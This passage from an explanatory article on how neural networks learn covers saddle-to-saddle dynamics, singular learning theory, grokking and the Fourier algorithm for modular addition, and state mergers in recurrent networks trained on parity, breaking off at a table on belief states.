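2. Let each dormant neuron change direction to increase its utility, defined as the average over all inputs of the neuron's output times the residual. A neuron with positive utility also grows, but its direction changes much faster than its size. The loss stays on a plateau.
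3. When the first dormant neuron reaches a set size, make it active.
4. Adjust all the active neurons together until the loss stops falling. This produces the sudden drop.

A neuron's growth depends on its utility over time, so the procedure predicts both the timing and the size of each drop. In a linear network, the highest utility is half the strength of the strongest unlearned mode, so the procedure gives the same learning order as the exact solution. Kunin and colleagues also applied the procedure to a simplified transformer that learns to do linear regression on examples in its input. Its attention heads learn the directions in which the data vary one at a time, starting with the direction of greatest variation. In modular addition, the procedure predicts the order in which wave frequencies appear.

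Kunin and colleagues proved that the procedure matches gradient descent with tiny steps, but their proof covers only the networks that give each input its own pair of weights, in the limit where the starting weights shrink to zero. In the other cases, they compared the procedure with simulations and found a close match. They also note that real loss curves often don't have visible steps. A smooth curve might be the sum of many small drops, but then the curve alone can't confirm the theory.

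A better test is to change the strengths and see whether the order changes. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026) does this for classifiers trained on data where some classes are rare. In its simplified model, the features for common classes are stronger, so the classifier learns them earlier. Giving more weight to mistakes on rare classes makes the strengths more equal, so the classifier learns the features at more similar times.

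The more general claim that networks learn simple functions first has exceptions. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) found that networks learned simpler mappings faster in most settings, but the pattern reversed for one image network trained with Adam. The pattern held under ordinary gradient descent, so the order can't depend on the data alone.

### Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory also predicts stages, but in Bayesian learning rather than gradient descent. Bayesian learning assigns a probability to every possible setting of the weights. A solution can therefore become more probable because it fits the data better or because many nearby settings work almost as well.

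The local learning coefficient, λ, measures how quickly the volume of low-loss weight settings near a solution shrinks as we demand a lower loss. The volume of settings with a loss at most ε above the solution's own is roughly proportional to ε^λ. A network with d weights and a single best setting normally has λ = d/2. A smaller λ means that the weights can vary in more ways with little increase in loss, and the theory counts such a solution as simpler.

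The late adder, whose hidden units hold a and b, has six weights, but it adds correctly whenever W₂W₁ = (1, 1). This equation imposes only two conditions on the weights, and each contributes ½ to λ, so λ is 1 instead of the 3 that six conditions would give.

With n training examples, Bayesian learning favours the region of weights with the lowest value of approximately

n × loss + λ × ln(n)

Suppose one solution has a loss 0.01 lower than another's, but its λ is higher by 5. With 1,000 examples, its better fit gives it an advantage of 10 and its extra complexity a penalty of about 35, so the simpler solution is preferred. With 10,000 examples, the advantage grows to 100 and the penalty only to about 46, so the more complex solution is preferred. The preference switches at around 4,200 examples. Such a switch is known in the theory as a phase transition.

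Developmental interpretability looks for similar transitions in real training by estimating λ as the weights change. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), the estimates jump at particular moments as new internal structure forms. Hoogland and colleagues divided the training of a small language model into five stages, which *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) describes:

- The model learns common pairs of tokens.
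- It learns longer patterns, including some with gaps.
- Attention heads that look at the previous token begin to form.
- Induction heads, which help continue repeated sequences, begin to form.
- The model changes again, but the researchers couldn't determine what the main change was.

The fifth stage shows a weakness of the method, which can detect a change without identifying what the network learned. *Math for AI safety* describes the validation so far as preliminary and mostly limited to small networks. Researchers have also used related measurements to find tens of thousands of candidate structures in a billion-parameter language model, but they still have to show what these structures do.

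The theory also differs from actual training in two ways. Bayesian learning compares all weight settings at once, whereas gradient descent follows one path from one starting point and may never reach the most probable region. The theory's transitions also happen as the number of examples grows, while a network can pass through stages during repeated training on the same examples. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) treats the Bayesian account as an idealised model of training, to be tested on real networks.

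Every two-layer linear network that adds correctly with two hidden units has λ = 1, so λ can't be used to distinguish them. But their representations can differ depending on their initial weights. Gradient descent from tiny weights reaches a network that keeps only a + b in its hidden layer, while starting with large first-layer weights can preserve both a and b.

### When a feature gets its own direction

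The linear theory also helps explain when a feature has a consistent direction. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, consider objects that are square or round and red or blue. Subtracting the average activations for red circles from those for red squares gives a direction for shape, and doing the same with blue objects gives a second. If the two directions are parallel, a probe trained to recognise shape on red objects should also work on blue ones. Yang and colleagues measure how well the directions align by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they match exactly and 0 if they are perpendicular.

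The directions differ if the network also represents a specific combination of shape and colour. Suppose the mode for shape has strength 4, and the mode that separates red squares and blue circles from the other objects has strength 1. In the exactly solved network, the cosine similarity at the end of training is (4 − 1)/(4 + 1) = 0.6. The network learns shape much earlier than the combination, so with u₀ = 0.001, the similarity first rises to about 0.99, then falls as the weaker mode grows.

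Yang and colleagues prove a more general version of this result. In their linear model, the data determine the final similarity, while the size of the starting weights determines how high the similarity rises during training. With very small starting weights, the similarity can stay near 1 for so long that it looks permanent. Small image networks matched the model in one respect, since their similarity peaked lower when they started with larger weights.

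The theory also predicts that common nonlinear functions make such directions less consistent. Yang and colleagues tested this in Gemma 4, an open language model from Google, by removing the nonlinear function from one late block. The directions became more consistent for all 18 pairs of languages or similar bilingual concepts they tried. Probes generalised at least as well as before for 17 of them, but the average gain in accuracy was only about one percentage point.

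These results concern features that affect the output fairly directly, which many steps of an algorithm don't. In column addition, the carry depends on whether two digits add up to at least ten. No weighted sum of the digits can express this, so the carry can't be a mode of a linear network. The flow procedure allows nonlinear features but covers only two-layer networks, where each neuron's utility depends on its own contribution to the output. In a deeper network, a neuron that computes the carry may be useless until a later layer can use it. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) describes proving even the simpler claim that deep networks move from saddle to saddle throughout training as an open problem.

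## A worked case: how networks learn modular addition

Addition modulo p means adding two numbers and keeping only the remainder after division by p. A 12-hour clock does this with p = 12, so six hours after 8 o'clock is 2 o'clock. The remainder isn't a weighted sum of the inputs, so no linear network can compute it. The whole task fits in a table of p² questions and answers. Researchers understand the algorithm that networks learn for this task better than they understand almost any other learned algorithm.

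### Grokking

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on some of the entries in modular addition tables and tested whether they could fill in the rest. Each number was a separate symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4.

In the best-known run by Power and colleagues, a network trained on half of the table for division modulo 97. If zero is left out, this is subtraction modulo 96 with the symbols renamed. The network got nearly all the training entries right within 1,000 steps. It stayed close to chance on the unseen entries until about step 100,000, and took almost a million steps to get nearly all of them right. Power and colleagues named this delayed jump grokking.

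The delay depended strongly on the amount of data. When networks trained on 25–30% of the entries in a table for combining permutations of five objects, removing another 1% lengthened the median time to generalise by 40–50%. With much more data, accuracy on seen and unseen entries rose almost together. Weight decay more than halved the number of examples needed, compared with most other changes to the training method. On some tables, such as the one for x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the networks only memorised the training entries and never generalised, even with 95% of the table.

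When Power and colleagues plotted the output weights of a network that had learned modular addition, the numbers lay around a circle in the order produced by repeatedly adding 8. This was a hint about how the network did the addition.

### Adding angles

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network computes. Theirs was a one-layer transformer trained on 30% of the 12,769 pairs for p = 113. It places the numbers around a circle and adds their angles:

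1. Choose a frequency k. Turn a and b into the angles A = 2πka/p and B = 2πkb/p, and represent each by its cosine and sine.
2. Multiply these values to get the cosine and sine of the combined angle:

   cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

   sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

3. Give each possible answer c, with angle C = 2πkc/p, the score

   cos(A + B) cos C + sin(A + B) sin C = cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

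4. Repeat this for several frequencies, add the scores and choose the answer with the highest total.

The network needs no separate step for the remainder, because an angle that passes a full turn comes back to the same point.

Take p = 5, k = 1, a = 3 and b = 4. The angles are 216° and 288°, which correspond to the points (−0.809, −0.588) and (0.309, −0.951). The identities give (−0.809, 0.588), which is the point at 144°, where the number 2 sits. And 3 + 4 = 7 does leave a remainder of 2. The scores for k = 1 and k = 2 are:

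| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | −0.809 | 0.309 | 1 | 0.309 | −0.809 |
| k = 2 | 0.309 | −0.809 | 1 | −0.809 | 0.309 |
| Total | −0.5 | −0.5 | 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

With one frequency, the right answer scores 0.691 higher than its closest rivals. With both, it scores 2.5 higher than every rival, or 1.25 per frequency. The margin per frequency grows because the right answer scores highest at both frequencies, while the wrong answers that come closest are different at each.

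This matters much more when p is large. For p = 113, any single frequency gives a lead of only about 0.0015, so a little noise would change the answer. Nanda and colleagues' network used five frequencies, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If we weight these equally, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6.

### Checking the algorithm

Nanda and colleagues first noticed that the network's weights were periodic. The vectors for the input numbers had sizable components at only six of the 56 possible frequencies, and the later layers used five of those.

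They then followed the computation towards the output. The final weights read almost exclusively from ten directions in the neurons' activations, one for the cosine and one for the sine of each frequency. Along the cosine direction for k = 14, the activations were close to

44.6 cos A cos B − 43.6 sin A sin B

which is nearly a multiple of cos(A + B), as the identity requires. In all ten directions, a single term of this kind explained at least 93% of the variance. Most neurons also worked at one frequency. For 433 of the 512, a formula using the sines and cosines of one frequency explained more than 85% of the variance.

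The interventions are the strongest evidence. Removing the ten directions from the activations raised the loss from 0.00000024 to 5.27, which is worse than giving all 113 answers equal probability. Keeping only the ten directions halved the loss, so the rest of the activity slightly hurt performance. Replacing the 433 neurons' activations with the fitted formulas raised the loss by only 3%.

A flexible alignment map can match almost any algorithm to a network, but this is less of a concern here because sines and cosines are fixed functions and the ten directions come from the network's own output weights. These tests best establish the final stage, where the network turns cos(A + B) and sin(A + B) into scores. A network can compute those two quantities in more than one way.

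### Gradual change before the jump

Knowing the final algorithm, Nanda and colleagues could look for it earlier in training. They defined two progress measures, which are quantities that change smoothly before a sudden change in behaviour:

- **Restricted loss** is the loss when only the five key frequencies remain in the output. It falls as the Fourier algorithm starts to work.
- **Excluded loss** is the loss on the training examples when those five frequencies are missing. It rises as the network comes to depend on the algorithm for answers it had memorised.

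During the first 1,400 epochs (passes through the training data), the network memorised. Both the training loss and the excluded loss fell, so the key frequencies weren't yet contributing. The network then built the algorithm until about epoch 9,400. The excluded loss rose, the restricted loss began to fall and the weights shrank, but the ordinary training and test losses barely changed, leaving test performance poor. Between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, the network lost what remained of the memorised solution, and the test loss dropped suddenly.

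A partly built algorithm doesn't help much on unseen pairs while the memorised solution still adds large, irrelevant contributions to the scores. This explains how gradual changes in the weights can produce a jump in accuracy. But calculating the progress measures requires the five frequencies, which come from the finished network. Barez and colleagues note that researchers typically derive progress measures from the finished network and then apply them to earlier stages of training. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that their measures can't predict when the jump will happen.

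Weight decay seems to drive the change. The Fourier algorithm fits the data with smaller weights than memorisation does, so the penalty favours it once the training loss is near zero. In Nanda and colleagues' experiments, networks didn't grok without weight decay or some other regularisation (a pressure towards simpler solutions). Yet Power and colleagues' million-step run used no weight decay. Thilak and colleagues suggest that instabilities in the training method can have a similar effect, so an explicit penalty may be only one way to cause grokking.

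In 2023 Varma and colleagues turned this idea into a theory that makes predictions. Memorising takes more weight with every extra example, while the general algorithm takes about the same weight however many examples there are. So the general algorithm should need less weight than memorising only above some critical number of examples. If we continue training a grokked network on fewer examples than that, it should go back to memorising, which they called ungrokking. Near the critical number, a network should generalise only partly, which they called semi-grokking. According to Barez and colleagues, experiments confirmed both.

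Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, describe grokking in terms of the overall size of the weights. Plotted against weight size, the training loss is L-shaped and stays low for all large weights, while the test loss is U-shaped and is low only at intermediate sizes. A network that starts with large weights can therefore fit its training data quickly, then drift slowly towards the weight size at which it generalises. By controlling weight size, Liu and colleagues produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on algorithmic tasks. So grokking isn't specific to arithmetic, and a network can learn arithmetic without it.

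### Clocks and pizzas

Multiplying cosines is awkward for a network that mostly computes weighted sums. Attention can do it, because the weight a head gives one number can depend on another. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied a transformer whose attention is constant and therefore only adds the vectors for the two numbers. For p = 59, the transformer still learned the task and placed the numbers on circles, but it used a different procedure, which Zhong and colleagues call the pizza algorithm to distinguish it from the clock algorithm of Nanda and colleagues.

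The pizza algorithm averages the points for a and b. With p = 5 and k = 1, the midpoint of 3 and 4 lies at 252° and the midpoint of 0 and 2 lies at 72°. These midpoints are on opposite sides of the centre but on the same line through it, and both pairs add up to 2 modulo 5. Each possible sum has its own line, so the network only has to identify the midpoint's line. The regions around the lines look like slices of a pizza. The network can identify the line using absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLUs, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and doubling the angle makes opposite directions coincide.

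The resulting score is approximately

|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

The first factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, and the second is the clock's score. The first factor makes the network less confident when a and b are far apart on the circle. The right answer scores 0.809 for 3 + 4 but only 0.309 for 0 + 2, whereas a clock network gives it 1 in both cases. On a 12-hour circle, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, so the pizza algorithm can't distinguish these sums. Extra frequencies help here too, since numbers that are opposite on one circle can be close on another.

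This difference provides a test of which algorithm a network uses. The scores for right answers depended strongly on a − b in the network with constant attention, but not in an ordinary transformer. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of the constant-attention network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the scores and the clock formula about 75%. Someone who had tried only the clock formula might have thought 75% was a fairly good fit.

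Zhong and colleagues then blended constant and learned attention in varying proportions. Networks with mostly constant attention learned the pizza algorithm and those with mostly learned attention learned the clock, with a fairly sharp transition. In wider networks, the transition came at a higher share of learned attention. They attribute this to width making the ordinary layers more capable, which favours the pizza. Some networks seemed to use both algorithms, at different frequencies.

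Many networks fitted neither description. Among transformers that solved the task perfectly, only 34% of those with one layer and 6–12% of those with two to four layers met the researchers' standard for circular representations. Others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves. The true share of Fourier solutions may be higher, because the standard is strict and a network with two circles of equal size could fail it if the statistical method for finding circles mixed them together. Still, these results are a reason not to assume that all networks add modulo p in the same way.

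At a more abstract level, the clock and pizza algorithms follow the same procedure. Both turn numbers into angles and favour the answer whose angle matches the sum.

### Why training favours waves

A network could solve the task without waves, so their appearance needs an explanation. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) derives them from a preference for large margins. The margin is the smallest gap, across all inputs, between the score of the right answer and the highest score of a wrong one. Scaling up the weights increases the margin, so a fair comparison holds their total size fixed. Wei and colleagues proved in 2019 that, as weight decay becomes very weak, the margin of the best solution under the training objective approaches the largest possible value.

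Morwani and colleagues studied networks with one hidden layer, in which each neuron adds a weight for a to a weight for b and squares the result:

(u_a + v_b)² = u_a² + 2u_a v_b + v_b²

The middle term supplies the products that the clock algorithm needs. The neuron then multiplies this value by an output weight w_c for each possible answer c.

Any list of p weights can be written as a sum of waves, so the neuron's average contribution to the margin is a sum over frequencies. Each term is a product of three wave sizes, one each for u, v and w. The best neuron has all its weight in one frequency. Splitting its squared weights equally between two frequencies would shrink each wave by a factor of √2 and each product by a factor of 2√2, so the two products together would be 71% as large as the original one.

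A whole network, however, gets the largest margin by using all the frequencies. For example, with p = 5, the margin is 0.691 if the score for k = 1 has a strength of 1, and 1.25 if k = 1 and k = 2 each have a strength of ½. Morwani and colleagues measure weight size by adding up the cubes of the neurons' sizes. Splitting the strength doesn't increase this total, because a neuron's output also grows with the cube of its size. They proved that, with at least 4(p − 1) neurons, every maximum-margin network has one frequency per neuron and uses every frequency at least once.

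Trained networks with squared activations and the matching penalty came close to the predicted margin, and each neuron had almost all its power at one frequency. With ReLUs and ordinary weight decay, the strongest frequency had about 90% of the power, so the conclusion holds approximately outside the proof's exact conditions. But the theorem describes the best solution and doesn't show that gradient descent reaches it. Nanda and colleagues' transformer used only five of the 56 possible frequencies.

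### Which frequency comes first

Kunin and colleagues applied their procedure of dormant and active neurons to a similar network to study how it changes during training. They encoded each number as a shifted copy of a fixed list of p values. Any such list is a sum of waves, some stronger than others. A dormant neuron's highest possible utility is proportional to the cube of the strength of the strongest wave the network hasn't learned. The network therefore learns the waves from strongest to weakest, with a group of neurons for each.

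In one example, p = 20 and the list contained frequencies 1, 3 and 5 with strengths of 10, 5 and 2.5. Under the theory, the loss should fall from 6.56 to 1.56, then to 0.31, then to zero, as the network learns the frequencies in that order. Gradient descent followed this path closely. The later plateaus are long because utility scales with the cube of a wave's strength, so halving the strength cuts the utility to an eighth.

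Most experiments encode each number as a vector with a 1 in that number's position and zeros elsewhere. This encoding contains all frequencies equally, so the theory gives no reason for the network to learn one first, and the random starting weights must determine the order. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) helps explain how. In its analysis, the gradient separates into one part per frequency, and a neuron's output weights at a given frequency grow with the square of its input weights at that frequency. A frequency with a small head start should therefore increase its lead. This would also explain why networks with different starting weights end up with different frequencies.

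*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) objects that an earlier analysis of training presupposed that waves are relevant to modular addition by writing the weights as waves. It tries instead to derive the waves from statistics of the training data. The objection is only partly right. The earlier theorists did know to use waves because people had already found them in trained networks. But any weights can be written this way, so the finding that each neuron settles on a single frequency is still a real result.

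### From clocks to other groups

The explanation extends from modular addition to other groups. A group is a set of reversible operations that we can carry out one after another, such as the rotations and reflections of a triangle, where the order matters, unlike in addition. For these groups, irreducible representations replace the frequencies. Each representation describes every operation by a small matrix, so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining operations. For some groups, including the permutations of up to five objects, Morwani and colleagues proved that each neuron in a maximum-margin network uses a single representation.

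Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Group Composition*, gave two-layer networks a sequence of k operations and trained them to output the combined result. (Here k is the length of the sequence.) They proved that, as the starting weights shrink to zero, the networks learn one representation at a time. The proof assumes that neurons which have taken on a representation keep it, which matches what the researchers observed. The next representation to appear is the one with the largest value of

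(strength in the encoding)^(k+1) / (C × n)^((k−1)/2)

where n is the size of the matrices and C is 1 for representations equivalent to their complex conjugates and 2 for the others. At equal strength, smaller matrices come first. For the triangle, the formula favours a 1 × 1 matrix over a 2 × 2 matrix by a factor of only 1.4 when k = 2, but by about 23 when k = 10. Chughtai and colleagues had suggested in 2023 that networks learn small representations first, but the evidence from pairs of operations was unclear. The formula explains why, and Marchetti and colleagues found a much clearer order with longer sequences.

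Two-layer networks also scale poorly to longer sequences. For addition modulo 5, Marchetti and colleagues' construction needs 12 hidden neurons to add two numbers and 11,264 to add ten. Deeper or recurrent networks could avoid this growth by combining a few elements at a time, but they show only that such solutions exist, with some experimental evidence that recurrent networks find them.

In both this work and that of Kunin and colleagues, the networks train on every possible input. There are no unseen examples, so the theories don't explain the delay in grokking, though they do explain where the waves come from.

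### After the jump

Schiffman used Algorithmic Core Extraction to follow three two-layer transformers through grokking and well beyond it as they learned addition modulo 53. Around epoch 800, their accuracy on unseen pairs jumped and a compact core formed. Nanda and colleagues found that the algorithm forms well before the jump, but the two methods measure different things. A core has to be sufficient for good performance, whereas their measure, restricted loss, can detect an algorithm that doesn't yet work well enough to determine the answers.

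Schiffman also fitted a linear rule for how activations in the core change when the sum increases by 1. Before grokking, the rule's eigenvalues were scattered inside the circle of radius 1. At grokking they moved onto the circle, making the rule a set of rotations. Unlike Nanda and colleagues, Schiffman didn't have to assume sines and cosines to find this. However, any linear rule that correctly steps through 53 distinct sums must return to its starting point after 53 steps, which forces its eigenvalues onto the circle. The rule's success is informative because the core had only about 15 dimensions. In 52 dimensions, such a rule would exist for almost any arrangement of the 53 sums.

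As training continued to epoch 20,000, the cores grew from about 15 to 50 dimensions and came to include nearly all of the 26 possible frequencies. The number of dimensions sufficient for the task stayed about the same, but researchers had to remove more and more dimensions to reduce performance to chance. When Schiffman turned off weight decay after grokking, the cores stayed small.

Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, can favour a representation with more frequencies because it penalises the sum of squares, which is smaller when the margin comes from many frequencies. With p = 5, a margin of 1 needs a strength of 1.45 from a single frequency, which has a square of 2.09. With two frequencies, a strength of 0.4 each is enough, and the squares add up to 0.32. The argument assumes that different frequencies use separate weights. If it is right, the five frequencies in Nanda and colleagues'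 network may have been a stage on the way to a solution with many more, like the one in Morwani and colleagues' theorem.

Schiffman derives the length of the delay from the same idea. In a simplified model, once the network has memorised the training data, weight decay of strength ω shifts weight towards the general solution, and the margin m changes at the rate

dm/dt = ω(¾cp − m)

where c is a constant. Grokking happens when m reaches a threshold. A larger p raises the level that m is heading for, so m reaches the threshold sooner. If p is below a critical value, m never gets there. The predicted delay is

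delay = −Ω ln(1 − p_crit/p)

where Ω is proportional to 1/ω. For large p, the delay is roughly proportional to 1/(ωp).

In experiments with 12 random starts per setting, the delay fell as ω^(−0.95), close to the predicted ω^(−1). The formula also fitted well across different values of p, with Ω at about 3,800 and p_crit at about 21. With these values, it gives a delay of about 2,500 steps for p = 43 and 930 for p = 97. Networks with p = 11, 13 or 17 hadn't grokked after 50,000 steps.

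The result for p is harder to interpret than the one for weight decay. A larger p means a larger table, so either the number of training examples or their share of the table has to change too. Power and colleagues showed that the amount of data strongly affects the delay, so the experiment doesn't show that extra frequencies shorten it.

### Predictions and later explanations

Researchers made the central discovery, the Fourier algorithm, without a theory. They had observed grokking, then found the algorithm by inspecting a trained network, and only later proved that waves maximise the margin. The pizza algorithm and the growth of the cores were also surprises that researchers explained afterwards. Such explanations can still be right, but people who already know the result can choose assumptions that fit it.

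Ungrokking and semi-grokking are the best examples of theory predicting new behaviour that experiments then confirmed. Researchers also derived the order of frequencies under an uneven encoding and the sharper order of representations in longer sequences, but they designed the encodings and ran the tests themselves, in networks chosen to suit the mathematics. Schiffman's law for the delay only partly fits this pattern, because others had already observed the effect of weight decay. The dependence on p followed from the model but required fitting two constants to the data.

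No theory yet predicts which frequencies an ordinary transformer will use when trained on part of the addition table or, before training starts, when it will grok. Based on experiments by Zhong and colleagues, we can guess from the architecture whether a network will learn the clock or the pizza algorithm, but that rule is drawn from observed runs, not derived mathematically.

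## How networks form internal states for sequence tasks

Modular addition takes two numbers, so a table can hold every answer, but many sequence tasks have no complete table because their inputs can be any length. In streaming parity, a network reads zeros and ones one at a time. After each digit, it outputs 0 if the number of ones so far is even and 1 if it is odd. Memorising the answers for all sequences of up to ten digits doesn't help with the eleventh digit, but a network that tracks only whether the number of ones is even or odd can handle sequences of any length.

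### Finite automata

A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states. Each state has an output, and each input symbol moves the machine to a particular next state. Parity needs two states, even and odd. Reading a 1 switches between them, and reading a 0 changes nothing.

Two histories (the digits read so far) can share a state exactly when the correct outputs will be the same for both, whatever digits follow. The histories 0 and 11 meet this condition. Having the same current output isn't enough. Suppose the task were to output 1 whenever the number of ones is a multiple of three. The correct output after either 1 or 11 is 0, but if the next digit is 1, the correct output is still 0 for the first history and is 1 for the second. This task therefore needs three states.

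A recurrent network has a similar structure. When it reads the symbol xₜ, its activations and output become

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ)  and  yₜ = g(hₜ)

Only the activation vector h carries information forward, so if two histories produce the same h, the network will respond identically to any later inputs they share. Van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, used this fact to extract automata from recurrent networks. They ran a network on every training sequence, treated each resulting activation vector as a state, and recorded which state each new digit led to. They counted two vectors as the same state if the distance between them was below a small threshold.

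### From a tree to a finite machine

Their network had one recurrent layer of 100 units and small starting weights. They trained it on all sequences of up to ten digits by gradient descent, without weight decay, and extracted an automaton after every pass through the data.

At first the automaton had few states and random outputs, because the tiny weights made all the activations similar. It then grew into a complete tree with a separate state for each sequence. A full tree of this depth has 2,047 states, counting the empty sequence. The tree fits the training data but gives no reason to expect correct answers for eleven-digit sequences.

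When the training loss reached zero, states began to merge, meaning that training made the representations of two input sequences identical. Eventually every transition led to an existing state, and the error on longer sequences fell suddenly at all lengths at once. Van Rossem and Saxe tested sequences of up to 10,000 digits, and the loss went to zero on these too.

Some researchers argue that a finite automaton must be right at every length if the training data include all sequences as long as the number of states in the task's own automaton, which is two for parity. This condition is too weak. Suppose the training data include every sequence of up to ten digits. A network that restarted its count after ten digits would fit all these data and still have finitely many states. But if every state of the network can be reached within nine digits, the training data test every transition, and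 correct transitions give the right answer at any length.

### Why nearby states merge

In a space with 100 dimensions, activations are unlikely to coincide by chance. Van Rossem and Saxe explain why the activations for different histories merge by appealing to smoothness, meaning that similar activations produce similar outputs. Suppose two histories have similar activations and should both give 1, but the network outputs 1 for the first and 0.8 for the second. Moving the second history's activations towards the first's moves its output towards 1, so gradient descent can reduce the loss by bringing them together. If the correct outputs differ, gradient descent moves the activations apart for the same reason.

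Gradient descent can also fix the error by making the output less sensitive to the difference between the histories. Let d be the distance between their activations and s the steepness with which the output changes along the line between them. The outputs differ by s × d, which should be zero. If d and s can change equally fast, d shrinks at a rate proportional to s²d and s at a rate proportional to sd². As with the two layers of a linear network, s² − d² stays constant, so whichever quantity starts smaller reaches zero.

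The histories merge when d = 0.1 and s = 0.5. With d = 0.5 and s = 0.1, they stay about 0.49 apart, and the output becomes flat between them.

More data makes two histories more likely to merge. The training set usually contains many continuations of the same two histories, and the output after each continuation has its own steepness. All the continuations affect the same two activation vectors, but each one affects only its own steepness. With N continuations, the histories merge if d² is less than N times the average s². In the second example, d² is 0.25 and s² is 0.01, so 100 continuations are enough for the histories to merge.

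The starting weights determine the initial values of d and s. When the weights are small, each step of the network shrinks the difference between two histories. Longer histories therefore start closer together, and outputs after longer continuations are less sensitive to the difference. Combining these effects gives the merger condition. Two histories merge if

y*₁ᵢ = y*₂ᵢ for every continuation i, and C < N·G^(n−m)

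The symbols are:

- y*₁ᵢ and y*₂ᵢ are the right outputs when continuation i follows the first and second history.
- N is the number of continuations in the training data.
- G is the average factor by which one step shrinks differences at the start of training. It is below 1 when the weights are small.
- m is the length of the shorter history.
- n is the length of the shortest continuation. Here it is 0, because the network has to give an output before reading anything more.
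- C is an unknown constant that depends on the architecture.

With n = 0 and m = 6, the factor G^(n−m) is 64 if G is 0.5, but only 1.9 if G is 0.9. Mergers therefore need small starting weights, enough data and long enough histories. However, each extra digit in a history roughly halves the number of continuations that fit within ten digits, so longer histories merge more easily only if G is below about ½. The small weights in this experiment easily meet this condition.

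### How well the merger theory holds up

Van Rossem and Saxe found that all 103,460 pairs of histories that merged agreed on every future output. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the network gives merged histories the same output. If the correct outputs differed, it would get one wrong, so a network that fits its training data perfectly could hardly have produced any other result.

The theory's other predictions are more informative. Mergers appeared only when the shorter history exceeded a certain length, as the condition implies. Van Rossem and Saxe also varied the amount of data and the size of the starting weights. Every network fitted its training data, but accuracy on 100-digit sequences jumped from chance to 100% across a sharp boundary. The successful networks had more data and smaller starting weights. Small weights also favour rich training in general, so the boundary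 alone doesn't show that mergers cause the success, but the number of states also fell across it.

The final automaton had far more than two states because short histories tend not to merge. Some longer histories also stayed separate even though they led to the same future outputs, perhaps because their activations never came close enough. Hopcroft's algorithm, a standard method for combining states that no future input can distinguish, reduced the automaton to the two-state machine for parity. Two networks could therefore learn different automata that produce the same outputs.

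The simplest version of the theory doesn't explain why the tree grows first, because in that version agreeing histories only move closer together. Van Rossem and Saxe therefore made a second version in which two histories can move at different speeds. A longer history passes through the same weights more times, so a change in the weights should move its activations faster. As a result, the two histories may separate before they merge. In the trained networks, pairs with a larger difference in length separated first more often.

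The average distance between activations never decreased during training, which ruled out the possibility that all the activations had shrunk together until many fell within the threshold. The results were similar with a different nonlinear function and on tasks defined by random automata with up to seven states.

The theory considers only two histories at a time and assumes their activations and outputs can change independently, although they all depend on the same weights. It also can't predict where the boundary will fall, because C is unknown.

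Transformers are a more serious limit on this explanation because they don't apply the same update at each symbol, so a merger doesn't send them back to an earlier state. In a transformer trained on subtraction modulo 96, the number of distinct states in the attention matrix (the table of how much each position draws on the others) rose and then fell, but the hidden layer showed no clear mergers. The attention result also depends on the threshold for counting two states as the same. With a much larger or smaller threshold, the count was either one state or every possible state throughout training.

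### Turning recurrent networks into programs

An automaton with many states can be hard to understand even when it is correct. In 2024 a method called MIPS went a step further and turned recurrent networks into short Python programs. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, describe four steps:

1. Train recurrent networks of various sizes and look for the smallest that solves the task perfectly.
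2. Simplify its weights with transformations that leave its behaviour unchanged.
3. Group the activations into clusters and treat each cluster as a state. If the clusters form a grid, label them with whole numbers. If their number is a power of two, label them with bits.
4. Search for the simplest formulas that reproduce the transitions and outputs, then insert them into a program.

In a network that adds binary numbers, the activations formed four clusters, one for each combination of output bit and carry bit. The method identified the carry without anyone specifying it in advance.

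MIPS solved 32 of the benchmark's 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, then a leading language model, solved 30 when given examples of the same tasks, and MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo didn't. Language models have since become much better at programming, so the comparison is mainly of historical interest. The benchmark excluded tasks that the recurrent networks failed to learn.

Labelling the clusters was a bottleneck because MIPS tried every way of assigning bits to them. Four clusters allow 24 assignments, eight allow 40,320, and sixteen allow about 2 × 10¹³. MIPS kept the assignment that gave the shortest program, which assumes that the network's own procedure is simple. Researchers have proposed similar complexity penalties for alignment maps.

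Later work on extraction uses other kinds of automata. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) builds a tree from a network's recorded activations and then merges similar states, the same order in which the parity network developed.

### Belief states

In parity, the history determines the state, but a reader of text often can't be sure what kind of passage it is or where it is going. A hidden Markov model is a simple way to represent a source like this. It moves between hidden states at random and emits a symbol with each move. Someone who sees only the symbols can at best work out how probable each hidden state is. This set of probabilities is called a belief state.

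Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, illustrate this with a process that cycles through a 0, a 1 and a random digit. We name its hidden states Zero, One and Random after the digit that comes next. Before seeing any digits, we give each state a probability of ⅓.

Suppose the first digit is 1. The process can't have been in Zero. If it was in One, it was certain to emit a 1 and is now in Random. If it was in Random, it had a 50% chance of emitting a 1 and is now in Zero. The two possibilities have weights of ⅓ and ⅙, so after rescaling, our belief is ⅔ for Random and ⅓ for Zero. The same calculation gives the other rows:

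| History | Zero | One | Random | Chance that the next digit is 0 | Chance that the digit after it is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
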